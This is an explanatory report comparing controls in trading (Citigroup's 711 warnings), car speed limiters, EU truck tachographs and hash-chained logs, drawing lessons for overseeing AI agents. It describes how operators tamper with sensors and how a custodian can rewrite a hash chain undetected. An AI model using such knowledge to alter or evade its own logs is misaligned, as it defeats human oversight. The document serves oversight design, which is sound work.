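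### Citigroup's 711 warnings

An employee at Goldman removed a block. At Citigroup, a trader clicked past several hundred warnings at once. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how markets operate, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that he typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, which implies a price of roughly $7,650 a unit.

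At 8.56 a window opened with 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them, and the other 646 were soft warnings. The messages filled about 40 screens, but the system did not require the trader to read them all, and he overrode every soft warning without noticing his error. Another window then displayed the remaining total, about $196 billion, with a prompt to confirm, and he clicked "OK".

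The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that the warnings were of limited use because traders could click through them "with ease". One accident cannot establish how often traders did so, but the design made the warnings slow to read carefully and quick to dismiss. It also listed the messages about hard blocks among hundreds of routine ones, and a trader could dismiss the whole list with one click. This is the mechanical approval that Surapani and colleagues warn about. The final window did show the one number that mattered, but only after a long series of messages that the trader had already clicked through.

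The automatic controls did much better than the warnings, though they let a great deal past.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value still in the system |
|---|---|---|
| Order as the trader entered it | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Blocks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

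The hard blocks stopped only part of the order, mainly because they applied to each company's shares separately. Citigroup had set a maximum of $2 billion for each line in a basket. The $444 billion order averaged about $1.3 billion for each of 349 companies, and only the largest lines would have hit the limit. If each of the 65 hard blocks stopped one line, the remaining 284 averaged about $690 million. Citigroup later cut the maximum to $250 million.

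A hard block on the total value of the basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but nobody had added one in London. Citigroup had also raised the threshold at which an important control suspended live orders. It did so because markets were volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, and it had not reviewed the threshold since.

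The $1.4 billion that Citigroup sold was a small part of what its controls had let through. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads each order over the day to get close to the average price. This also acted as an unplanned rate limit and gave him time to find his mistake. He cancelled the remaining orders at 9.10, 14 minutes after the first window had opened. By then an index of shares in continental Europe had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, though it recovered quickly.

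Nobody else had alerted the trader. The desk that monitored internal orders and had the authority to release suspended ones was short of staff because of planned leave. It had handed over to another team at 8.48, eight minutes before the error. The covering team did not react to 284 alerts, each about an order above $25 million. A third team saw only eight of the alerts it should have seen, because its software filtered out the rest. The third team emailed the covering team at 9.31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. Citigroup's systems had recorded the problem in hundreds of entries within minutes, much as Knight's had in 97 emails.

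Citigroup had seen this weakness before, in May 2018, when an exchange rejected both halves of a paired purchase and sale because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split the purchase into two orders under the limit and sent the first, for 2 million shares. They did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction had closed, because the monitoring system listed alerts in sequence and did not rank them by size. The firm lost $2.7 million. A month later, its internal auditors rated controls at the desk's business 79% effective overall and found that all the controls they tested were operating effectively, although they judged four of the 19 to be badly designed. As at Knight, testing the existing controls did not reveal that others were missing. Citigroup also tested its algorithms one system at a time and never followed a faulty order from the trader's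 screen to the exchange.

The firm lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

### Keeping records that the regulator can reach

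All these findings depend on records that the firms themselves kept. In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep most kinds of these records for three or six years, while AWS keeps its history of gateway changes for 90 days. Paragraph (f) of the rule covers electronic storage and is meant to keep brokers from altering their records or refusing to hand them over.

For many years, paragraph (f) allowed only storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, which engineers call "write once, read many". In October 2022, the SEC amended the rule so that a broker may also use ordinary storage if the system keeps a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where there is one, and makes it possible to recreate the original record. In the terms used for agents' logs, the older method is tamper-resistant and the newer one is tamper-evident.

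The audit trail is easier to fit into modern software, where records constantly change for legitimate reasons. It also requires more trust, because anyone who can alter both the record and the trail can hide the change. Neither method ensures that a record is complete. Paragraph (f) governs how a broker stores the records that other rules require, so it alone would not have required Goldman to log each time an employee lifted a breaker.

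The rule used to require a broker that kept its records only in electronic form to have an independent outside party that could access the records and promised in writing to give them to regulators if the broker did not. Since the 2022 amendment, the broker can instead name one of its own senior executives to make that promise.

An outside party can still produce the records if the broker collapses or refuses to cooperate, but giving it access to confidential data also gives thieves a second target. An executive knows the systems better and is personally answerable for the promise to produce the records, but works for the firm that the records may incriminate. For an AI agent's log, the outside party looks safer because the operator may face a claim for damages.

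Either way, the promise is made only to regulators. An investor who got a bad price because of Knight's orders cannot use Rule 17a-4(f) to ask for Knight's log. The investor can read the regulator's published account, if there is one. The account of Knight's accident appeared more than 14 months after it happened, and the two British notices about Citigroup's appeared two years after. These accounts are detailed, but the firm has usually negotiated a settlement before they are published. They contain what the regulator needed to prove its case and may leave out what an investor would need to prove theirs.

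### Why orders are easier to limit than agents' actions

Trading is nearly ideal for automatic limits. Every order names a security, a quantity, a direction and usually a price, so software can calculate its value in money and add it to the value of all the others. An AI agent's actions have no common unit, so a firm cannot combine a deleted file, an email and a calendar change into a total that it could cap in advance.

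Orders reach an exchange through a small number of gateways, and the exchange keeps its own record of what arrived. A broker can therefore check nearly every order at one point, and an investigator can compare the broker's records with the exchange's. By contrast, an AI agent with a web browser and a command line can reach the same service in many ways. Any plan to give AI agents circuit breakers like those in markets would have to specify what the breaker counts and where it is placed.

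Exchanges can sometimes reverse mistaken trades. Goldman's loss fell from a possible $500 million to $38 million largely because exchanges cancelled or repriced trades afterwards. No comparable institution can recall a confidential file once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

The trading firms also had a strong financial reason to get their limits right. Knight's own loss was 38 times its penalty, and Goldman's was more than five times its penalty. Both firms still failed, even though they had a legal duty and their orders were uniform and passed through few gateways. An operator whose agent's mistakes mainly harm other people has less reason to spend money on limits, and would find them technically harder to build.

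## Speed limiters and alcohol interlocks in cars

Trading firms want their limits to work, but a driver who likes to speed may not. Designers of speed limiters and alcohol interlocks therefore have to plan for users who may try to defeat the device, while still providing a way to override it in an emergency.

### How a speed limiter works

The simplest speed limiter is a governor, which caps a vehicle at one top speed and is common in trucks. A governor set to 65 mph still allows 65 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) finds the local limit by matching the car's GPS position to a map, reading road signs with a camera, or both. Passive ISA only warns a driver who goes too fast. Active ISA holds the car's speed down and lets the driver lift the restriction only briefly.

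The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers can choose between a sound, a vibration, a push back from the accelerator pedal and active control of the car's speed. *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, from the European road safety group ETSC, explains that the driver must be able to override every type and to switch it off for the rest of the journey. The system comes back on the next time the car starts. The EU version is a soft limit even on cars that cut engine power at the limit, because the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator further.

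New York City chose a stricter design for its own cars, trucks and school buses. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that stops the vehicle from accelerating once it reaches a set margin above the posted limit. For most of the pilot that margin was 11 mph, the same margin at which the city's speed cameras start to issue tickets. Drivers cannot switch the device off, and the city's fleet managers control its settings remotely. A driver who needs to speed up, for instance to merge onto a highway, can press a dashboard button that lifts the cap for 15 seconds.

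The device does not brake, so a vehicle can still exceed the cap when it rolls downhill or enters a street with a lower limit before slowing down. The map can also be wrong, especially where a fast road runs beside or above a slow one. Fleet managers had to correct the map in such places by hand so that drivers would not need the override button just to keep up with traffic. If the device loses its GPS signal and cannot establish the limit, it applies either a preset top speed or no limit. The second option fails open, as Amazon's rate limits for agents do.

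### What happened in New York's fleet

Yahoodik and colleagues compared 270 vehicles with active ISA to 270 similar vehicles without it, over the 60 days before the device was switched on and the 60 days after. Most of the team worked at the Volpe Center, the US Department of Transportation's research centre, and one author worked for the city agency that ran and sponsored the pilot.

Much of New York's traffic moves too slowly for anyone to speed. The researchers therefore counted only the time when a vehicle was inside the city and travelling within 5 mph of the limit or above it, which was about a fifth of all driving time.

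| Share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with ISA | 3.17% | 1.14% |
| Vehicles without ISA | 3.13% | 3.43% |

Severe speeding fell by 64% in the vehicles with the device and rose slightly in the control group, so the weather, the season or a change in the city's traffic is unlikely to explain the drop. The device enforced the cap but had no visible effect on how people drove below it, since the time they spent up to 11 mph over the limit did not change.

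The fixed margin also made the cap loosest, relative to the speed limit, on slow streets, where speeding is most dangerous to pedestrians. Cars could go 44% over the limit on a 25 mph street (36 mph) but only 22% over on a 50 mph highway. Severe speeding fell by about 50% on the 25 mph streets and 82% on the 50 mph roads. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest that the city try a margin of 10% or 20% of the posted limit, or cut the margin to 5 or 6 mph on slow streets.

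Another 130 vehicles, which had a history of speeding tickets or alerts, are more relevant to court-ordered limiters. Their severe speeding fell by 49%, while their time between 1 and 11 mph over the limit rose slightly. This comparison covered only the 30 days before and 30 days after the limiters took effect and had no control group, and the researchers call it preliminary.

They also report that the device helped the worst drivers most. In the main group, 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records improved, compared with 89 of the 116 with the best records. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without any device, because a vehicle that ranks among the worst in one two-month period will often do better in the next by chance.

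Yahoodik and colleagues cite a Transport for London evaluation of buses with active ISA on two routes. In 20 mph zones, the time spent speeding fell from 15% to 1% on one route and from 18% to 3% on the other.

### How often drivers pressed the button

The best figures on overrides come from the first 50 vehicles in New York's pilot. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* (2023) reports about 600 override presses in 133,400 miles, or one about every 220 miles. Each press lifted the speed cap for 15 seconds, which adds up to about two and a half hours across all 50 vehicles over roughly four months. Most came in the early weeks, as drivers tried out the device. Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026), published when about 700 vehicles had the device, quotes Keith Kerman, the official in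 charge of the fleet, saying much the same.

Judging by these numbers, a limiter can probably still work with an override button, but the drivers had little reason to press it. Over most of the pilot's miles, they could already go 11 mph over the limit without it. They were also at work, in vehicles that their employer tracks live. Someone who lost their licence for driving at 110 mph and is now alone in their own car may use the button very differently. Kerman said that a programme for dangerous drivers would have to consider whether to include the button.

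The city knew how many times drivers had pressed the button but not why, and said in 2023 that it would look into the circumstances. The later evaluation by Yahoodik and colleagues doesn't count the presses, so it can't show whether the worst speeders pressed the button more than others did.

### Limiters by court order

American states have turned to limiters partly because taking away a licence does not stop people from driving. According to the findings in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), more than 70% of suspended drivers keep driving. Nothing in the car checks the licence to enforce a suspension, whereas a limiter restricts the car itself and still lets the driver get to work.

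Virginia's speed limiter programme began on 1 July 2026 and was the first in any state. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires a limiter on every vehicle that an enrolled driver owns, normally at the driver's expense. The device must record each attempt to bypass or tamper with it, and keep an electronic log that can reach the state commission running the programme within 24 hours of collection. Tampering with the device or trying to bypass it is a Class 1 misdemeanour, punishable by a fine, jail or both.

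The statute does not mention an override, but the devices have one. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that drivers can exceed the posted limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. This is in effect a rate limit on the override, but it resets with every start, while Washington's bill allows three overrides per calendar month.

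The two states differ most over the data. Washington's bill makes the device company the custodian of the data and exempts it from public records requests. Without a court order, the company may share only installation and removal records. There is a good privacy argument for this, because a log of speed and position shows where a person goes. However, the restriction also limits what authorities can learn about overrides. Fortune reported that authorities would be alerted whenever a driver with a court-ordered limiter pressed the override button, but Washington's bill appears to rule out such alerts unless a court has ordered them.

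Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Intelligent speed assistance device* (2026), tampering with the device will be a gross misdemeanour from 1 January 2029, for the driver and for anyone who knowingly helps.

| Design | How the driver can exceed the cap | Who receives the record |
|---|---|---|
| New cars in the EU | Press the pedal harder, or switch the system off for the journey | Approval authorities, as ratios supplied by the carmaker |
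| New York City's fleet | Press a button that lifts the cap for 15 seconds | The city, as the driver's employer |
| Virginia | 5 mph over for 30 seconds, twice per start | A state commission |
| Washington, from 2029 | Three overrides a month | The device company; others mostly need a court order |

None of these arrangements is designed for a pedestrian the driver hits. Washington's bill at least does not rule out access through a court. Virginia's statute names only the commission as a recipient and does not mention injured people.

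By autumn 2026 the programmes were still very small. Harmon (2026) reported in October, in *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*, that Virginia had 145 referrals and 90 installed devices after three months. Hurd put the number of drivers at about 100 in early November, one of whom was already in trouble for tampering. One known case is weak evidence of how common tampering is, since the authorities can count only detected attempts.

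Other places are following, with different rules. *Speed limiters are moving beyond trucks. What happens next?*, from the truckers' magazine Land Line, lists programmes starting in Arizona in July 2027, Illinois and Hawaii in January 2028, and Georgia in July 2028. Arizona's devices must let drivers go 10 mph over the limit for 60 seconds. Land Line dates Maryland's start to 1 October 2026, although it had expected 2027 in *Super speeders could soon lose control to new safety tech* (2026). From 2027, New York City drivers with 16 or more speed-camera tickets in a year will have to install a limiter or lose their registration. Streetsblog NYC estimates that this covers 15,000 people, far more than Virginia has enrolled.

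Virginia's orders typically last six months, but New York's evaluation doesn't show how people drive once the device is removed, because the researchers only compared vehicles before and after switching it on. Speeding below the cap didn't change, which is a reason to doubt that drivers learn to slow down by using the device.

### Alcohol interlocks

More than 30 American states use alcohol interlocks, according to Land Line, and lawmakers often cite them as the model for speed limiters. The driver has to blow into a breath tester before the car will start (Lewiston Tribune, 2025). If the reading is too high, the device locks the ignition.

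An interlock can be a hard limit because it makes its main check while the car is stationary. If it wrongly refuses a sober driver, the driver is stranded, but the car isn't in anyone's way. A speed limiter acts on a moving car, so a wrong decision can cause a crash. This is why legislators who want limiters to resemble interlocks still tend to allow an override.

The interlock has the same difficulty once the car is moving. It requires repeat tests during the journey so that a driver can't pass once and then drink. It can safely stop a parked car from starting, but cutting the engine in traffic would be dangerous, so it logs failed and missed tests during the journey instead. The vendor passes this record to a court or licensing body, which can punish the driver later.

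An agent's designer could divide actions in the same way. Blocking a payment before it starts usually does little harm, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish would.

### Choosing an override

A limiter can do without an override if its cap is almost never wrong, as with a truck governor set at 65 mph, since few emergencies call for more speed. A cap that follows the posted limit needs an override because the map may be wrong. Hurd describes Virginia drivers whose devices placed them on the wrong road, and gives the example of a car on a 65 mph highway that the device treats as being on a 35 mph street. The permitted override would raise that car's cap only to 40 mph. New York's button handles this kind of error better because it suspends the cap entirely for 15 seconds. That is not long on a highway, though, and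 a lasting fix requires a more accurate map.

A free override, as in the EU, makes such errors nearly harmless and is easier for the public to accept. Yahoodik and colleagues cite a survey of 1,802 American drivers in which 64% found passive ISA acceptable and about 52% accepted active ISA. Frequent speeders were less willing to accept any version. A free override therefore works best for people who meant to obey the limit anyway, and it can't stop a driver who is determined to speed.

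EU regulators will be able to see how often drivers turn off or override intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Article 4 of Delegated Regulation 2021/1958, in the version published by the European Union (2023), requires carmakers to report the share of driving done with ISA on and off, and the share done with the limit observed or overridden. These figures can show that a design annoys people, but the reporting creates no consequences for individual drivers who override the system.

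For drivers who have already shown that they will speed, there are two ways to discourage misuse of the override. Washington limits drivers to three overrides a month. The device enforces the limit without anyone reading a log, but a driver who has a fourth real emergency that month can't override it. The other way is to log each override and have someone act on the log, and New York's fleet comes closest to this. Yahoodik and colleagues note that managers can remotely tighten the settings for a driver who misuses the button. The low number of presses is consistent with the idea that being watched deters misuse, but every driver in the pilot was watched and had a generous cap, so the figures can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of the cap.

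A driver merging onto a highway can't wait for someone else to approve an override, so review has to come afterwards. Review deters misuse only if someone has the job of reading the log, and nobody at Knight had the job of reading its warning emails. Virginia's commission can receive a driver's log within a day, and its staff could plausibly read every entry because there are only about 100 drivers. That would be harder in New York City, whose programme may cover 150 times as many.

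## Tachographs in trucks

In road haulage, an employer can gain from a driver's offence, whereas New York City had no reason to hide its own drivers' speeding from itself. If a driver stays at the wheel two hours longer than the law allows, the load arrives sooner and the employer earns more from the truck. A driver paid by the trip may earn more too. A log that either of them could secretly alter would be of little use to the authorities.

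The EU limits how long truck drivers may drive, for instance by requiring a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. It uses the tachograph, a sealed device that records the truck's speed and the driver's hours, to check compliance. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires one in most heavy trucks and many buses, and forbids anyone to falsify, hide or destroy its data. The tachograph warns drivers before they reach the limit on continuous driving and again when they pass it. It never stops the truck, so the limit is a soft one and enforcing it depends on the log.

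### What the unit records by itself

A motion sensor connected to the gearbox sends pulses to the vehicle unit, which turns them into speed and distance and stores the results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), which sets the technical rules, requires the unit to record the driver as driving whenever the truck moves, and the driver can't select another activity.

When the truck stops, the unit switches to "work" unless the driver selects a break. A driver who selects a break and spends the next hour unloading creates a false record without tampering with the equipment, so no seal can reveal it. Newer units must also record the truck's position whenever it loads or unloads, which should make some of these false breaks easier to spot.

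### Protecting the sensor

Someone who wants to hide driving time has to make a moving truck look stationary, so the sensor and its cable are obvious targets. A workshop pairs each sensor with a vehicle unit, which then checks that the motion data it receives come from that sensor. If the data stop arriving or fail the check, the unit logs a "motion data error".

This check shows where a reading came from, but the reading can still be false. Since June 2019, new trucks have therefore also needed a satellite receiver, and the unit compares the receiver's movement data with the sensor's reading. If the two disagree, the unit logs a "vehicle motion conflict". Someone could also fake the satellite signal. Authentication lets a receiver check that a satellite message is genuine, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) deals with authenticated messages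 from Galileo, the EU's navigation satellites.

The 2014 regulation also requires seals on the tachograph's components and on any connection vulnerable to tampering, including the one between the sensor and the gearbox. Approved workshops put their own mark on each seal, and the unit stores the seals' identifiers at every calibration, so an officer can detect a substituted seal as well as a broken one. A mechanic may break a seal to repair the truck, but a written statement giving the date, time and reason must stay on board, and an approved workshop must replace the seal within seven days.

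### Suspicious events

The vehicle unit logs an "event" when it detects something abnormal that "may result from a fraud attempt", as the European Union's regulation puts it. The European Commission (2016) lists more than a dozen types, including these:

| Event | What triggers it | What the unit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeeding | More than 60 seconds above the maximum that the law allows for the truck's speed limiter | The worst event on each of the last 10 days it happened, and the 5 worst in 365 days |
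| Driving without an appropriate card | The truck moves without a valid driver's card | The longest event on each of the last 10 days it happened, and the 5 longest in 365 days |
| Vehicle motion conflict | The satellite receiver contradicts the motion sensor | The same |
| Security breach attempt | Any other event that affects the security of the sensor, the unit or the satellite receiver | The 10 most recent of each type |

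If a log with limited memory kept only the latest entries, someone could overwrite a serious event by triggering many trivial ones. Keeping the worst or longest events of the past year prevents this for the first three event types in the table.

None of these events proves fraud. A loose connection can interrupt the sensor's data, and a driver without a card may have left it at home. The unit can't distinguish an accident from an attack, so a person has to investigate. If officers find enough evidence to reasonably suspect fraud, they can send the truck to a workshop for tests and remove any manipulation device as evidence.

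Drivers are also allowed to silence one of the alarms. When a journey falls outside the rules on driving hours, the driver can declare this on the unit, which then stops logging the absence of a card. The unit stores the declaration for about a year, so an officer can later ask whether it was true. This override changes only what the log contains, unlike the buttons on car speed limiters.

### Four cards

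People identify themselves to the tachograph with a smart card, and the type of card determines what they can do. National authorities issue all four types, which the European Commission distinguishes by colour.

| Card | What the holder can read | What the holder can change | Trace left in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (white), valid for up to five years | The driver's own record; the unit hides other drivers' names | Declarations of work, availability and breaks, but not driving time | Card insertions and activities, for at least 365 days |
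| Company (yellow) | Driver data from periods that the company has locked or that nobody has locked | Only the company's own lock | The 255 most recent locks and the latest download |
| Workshop (red), valid for up to one year | Data needed for testing, which the workshop can also download | Calibration, including the clock, the odometer and the speed limiter setting | The 20 most recent calibrations, with the workshop's name and card number |
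| Control officer (blue) | Everything in the unit and on drivers' cards | No settings, though the officer can check the calibration | The 20 most recent inspections |

The lock matters when a truck changes hands, because it prevents the new owner from reading the records of the previous owner's drivers. The European Union (1998) stated this principle before the current equipment existed, saying that drivers, their companies and the authorities must all be able to verify the data, but that a driver and a company should see only what concerns their own activities.

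The scheme also makes it harder for a custodian to hide evidence. The company downloads the data and keeps copies, but each download carries a digital signature, a code that lets anyone checking the file detect later changes. Downloading doesn't delete the original. Drivers carry much of the same information on their own cards, and an officer's card gives access to both the unit and the driver's card. A company that loses or edits its copy therefore can't count on having removed the evidence. By contrast, everyone who relies on the log of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents depends on a single custodian.

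The tachograph unit stores at least 365 days of driver activity before it overwrites the oldest entries. Companies must keep printouts and the paper sheets from older tachographs for at least a year. At roadside checks, drivers must be able to produce their card and any printouts and handwritten records from that day and the previous 56 days.

The unit also records the truck's speed every second, but it only has to keep the last 24 hours of driving. If a truck hits a cyclist and then goes back to being driven nine hours a day, the speed data from the collision could be gone within three days unless someone downloads them. The European Commission notes that the speed data may be useful for investigating accidents, although inspectors may not need them to check driving hours.

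An injured cyclist has no card for reading the tachograph. The EU regulation gives access to the control authorities and the transport company, and it limits the use of personal data to checking compliance with a list of road transport laws. An injured person therefore has to rely on the police or national court procedures, and someone needs to act quickly. The tachograph protects its log from tampering by an operator with a stake in the record much better than most agent software does, but it gives the affected party no more direct access.

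### The power of the workshop

The company can't alter the settings, so a workshop has to. The workshop card is the most powerful of the four, and several alarms, including those for motion conflicts and security breaches, do not operate while it is in use for calibration. This makes sense, since a workshop can't test or repair the equipment without disturbing it. But a dishonest calibration can distort every later reading even if all the seals stay intact.

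The regulation thus moves much of the trust from the haulage company to the workshop, which may depend on that company for business. It requires governments to prevent conflicts of interest between the two. Workshops need official approval and must have their procedures audited at least every two years, though the auditor doesn't have to visit. Governments must also carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. If a country audits only the minimum and chooses at random, a workshop can expect an average of one unannounced audit per decade.

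The calibration record is a further check because it includes the workshop's name and the old and new clock and odometer values. An approved workshop must also inspect every tachograph at least every two years and look for manipulation devices or traces of them. But a workshop that does both the calibration and the inspection is checking its own work.

An impact assessment by the European Commission (2011) listed "fraudulent or negligent workshops" among the reasons tachographs were still vulnerable, along with misused driver cards and weaknesses in encryption. It also concluded that seals did not properly reveal manipulation. Governments must now inform each other about workshops that break the rules and the penalties they receive. The regulation requires governments to publish the list of approved workshops, but not the offences.

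### Checking a truck without stopping it

Officers can't inspect every truck, and a thorough search for a manipulation device takes time. Tachographs in trucks first registered since June 2019 can therefore send a short report by radio to an officer's equipment while the truck is moving. The tachograph sends the report only when that equipment requests it, and both devices must authenticate themselves.

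The report contains the data most likely to indicate tampering: the latest security breach attempt, the longest power interruption, sensor faults, motion conflicts, driving without a valid card, changes to the clock and the dates of the last two calibrations. It also includes the registration number, the speed the tachograph is recording and whether the driver has exceeded the maximum driving time, but not the driver's name. An officer who measures the truck's speed independently can compare it with the tachograph's figure, but small differences don't prove tampering, because the rules allow the displayed speed to be wrong by up to 6 km/h.

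The regulation prohibits automatic fines based on this report. Officers may use it only to decide which trucks to stop, though they may still stop others at random. They must delete the data within three hours unless the report suggests manipulation. If the inspection doesn't confirm the manipulation, they must delete the data then too.

This is a sensible compromise between privacy and enforcement, and supervisors of AI agents could copy it. An outside inspector could first ask each operator to report a few warning signs, such as gaps in the log or recent changes to a limit, and request the full log only if those signs justify it.

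Since 2024, governments have had to equip their officers with these readers "to an appropriate extent", which largely leaves the number to each country. The system is of no use for a truck that never passes a reader, however good its tachograph is.

### What inspections have found

ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police forces, runs joint campaigns in which officers stop trucks and buses. ROADPOL's *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021) reports that in one week in February 2021, officers checked 240,924 trucks and 88,505 buses. They found 796 manipulated digital tachographs and another 4,255 cases of improperly managed tachographs. In October 2020, they had found 321 manipulations in checks of 206,304 trucks.

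Among trucks alone, detected manipulation rose from about 1.6 to 3.3 per 1,000 in a few months. ROADPOL takes this as evidence that manipulation is increasing, and a Dutch police officer who worked on the campaigns said that it grows every year. The figures do not by themselves show this, because detections can also double when officers get better at searching or when countries with specialist teams carry out more of the checks.

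They also don't show how many trucks have manipulated tachographs. A well-hidden device can pass a short roadside check, so the true share may be much higher than three in 1,000. But officers who select suspicious trucks will find more offences than they would in a random sample. A reliable estimate would require full workshop tests on randomly chosen trucks.

According to a European Parliament summary of a Commission enforcement report, offences involving the recording equipment made up 11% of all offences detected at roadside checks and company premises, up from 10% in the previous period. The summary also notes that manipulation had risen relative to other offences at the roadside. Another 24% of offences involved driving time records, and 7% involved missing records of other work. In total, about 42% of offences concerned records or recording equipment, up from 35% in the previous period.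 The rest concerned driving too long or resting too little. Many of the record offences may be carelessness, but a missing record can also hide a breach of the driving and rest rules.

Officers who inspect a company's premises can access the records of many drivers. Under EU law, at least half of the working days that officers check must be checked on these visits. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) puts the share at 47%, up from 40% in 2019–2020.

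The regulation lets each country set its own penalties, provided they are effective, proportionate, dissuasive and non-discriminatory, so the same manipulation can cost a company much more in one country than in another. Companies are liable for their drivers' offences and may not offer drivers any incentive to misuse the tachograph. However, a country may limit this liability to companies that have themselves failed to meet certain duties, such as training their drivers and checking how they use the equipment.

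### Speed limiters in trucks and buses

A separate law, Directive 92/6/EEC as amended, requires speed limiters in the same kinds of vehicles. The maximum is 90 km/h for trucks over 3.5 tonnes and 100 km/h for buses. Each limiter has one fixed top speed.

The tachograph provides a check on the limiter. A workshop enters the limiter's setting at calibration, and the tachograph logs an overspeeding event whenever the truck stays above the legal maximum setting for more than a minute. It also counts the events since an officer last checked them. A truck with many such events on flat roads probably has a faulty or altered limiter, though a heavy truck can also exceed the setting on a long descent.

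This check works only if the tachograph is accurate. If someone has tampered with the motion sensor so that it gives too low a speed, the truck can exceed its limit without the tachograph recording an event. An independent source of motion data, such as the satellite receiver, is therefore important for checking the limiter as well as the driving hours.

The events also stay in each truck until somebody downloads them, and the tachograph regulation doesn't require anyone to combine them into a national or European figure. This makes it hard to measure how well limiters work across the fleet.

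### Approval before sale

A manufacturer needs approval from a national authority to sell a tachograph in the EU. The authority requires one certificate that the device functions correctly, another from a single laboratory that it works with other manufacturers' units and cards, and a third for its security. According to the European Commission, the security certificate follows the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing computer products. Manufacturers must retest products at least every two years, and the authority can withdraw its approval if someone discovers a flaw.

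Since December 2017, most long-distance truck drivers in the United States have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Under Part 395 of the federal motor carrier safety rules, the manufacturer itself tests the device, certifies that it meets the standard and registers it with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. The agency can remove a device from its list if it does not comply, and companies that bought it then have to replace it.

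Self-certification lets new products reach the market quickly, but a poor device may be in use for a long time before the regulator removes it. It also relies on manufacturers to be honest, even though their customers may prefer a recorder that is easy to edit. Central approval removes much of the temptation to sell such a recorder, because a manufacturer can't weaken an approved product without first notifying the authority. It also ensures that an officer in one country can read the tachograph of a truck from another.

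The main drawback is delay. The Commission identified the weaknesses in seals, encryption and workshops in 2011, but new trucks did not need the redesigned tachograph until June 2019. Trucks working abroad with older units had until the end of 2024 or August 2025 to replace them, depending on the type of unit, and trucks that stay in one country may keep a first-generation digital unit until it wears out. Manufacturers must notify the authority of every software change, including security fixes, and may need new certificates before they can install the change.

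The security standard is also lower than the process might suggest, because the certification body only has to confirm that people with publicly available knowledge can't exploit known weaknesses. This rules out casual tampering, but a company that makes manipulation devices may know more than the public does. The regulation requires governments to ban the production, advertising and sale of such devices, which suggests that there is a market for them.

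Outside approval still seems worth the delay when a recorder's owner has a financial reason to falsify its records. ROADPOL's counts can't confirm this, since they include no comparable fleet with self-certified devices. Applying the same process to a whole AI agent would be difficult because its model and tools can change within weeks. Approving only the component that writes the log would be more practical, provided that developers keep it separate from the rest of the agent and rarely need to change it.

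## Logs that reveal tampering

A tachograph signs each file downloaded from it, so a company that edits the file leaves evidence. An AI agent's log usually doesn't come from a sealed device. It is often a file on a computer that the operator controls, where anyone with the right access can change a line. Cryptography can't prevent such edits, but it can make them detectable if someone outside the operator's control keeps a small amount of information.

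### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. Storing a hash beside each log entry would achieve little, because anyone who changed the entry could replace its hash too. A hash chain therefore calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

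H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose an agent makes four payments, and someone later changes the third from £900 to £90. A toy hash function can show the effect. It starts from zero and, for each payment, multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Edited payment | Recalculated hash |
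|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40 | 40 | £40 | 40 |
| 2 | £75 | 55 | £75 | 55 |
| 3 | £900 | 85 | £90 | 75 |
| 4 | £20 | 15 | £20 | 45 |

If the editor leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recalculates them gets 75 where the log has 85. Correcting the third hash makes the fourth one wrong, so the editor has to recalculate every hash from the edit to the end of the log.

The toy function is too weak for real use because a payment of £800 would also have produced 85. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same hash.

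An operator who holds the whole chain can rewrite it even if the hash function is stronger. Calculating the hashes needs no secret, so the operator can change the payment, recalculate the affected hashes and hand over a log with the hashes 40, 55, 75 and 45. Every hash is correct, so someone who sees only this version can't tell that another one existed.

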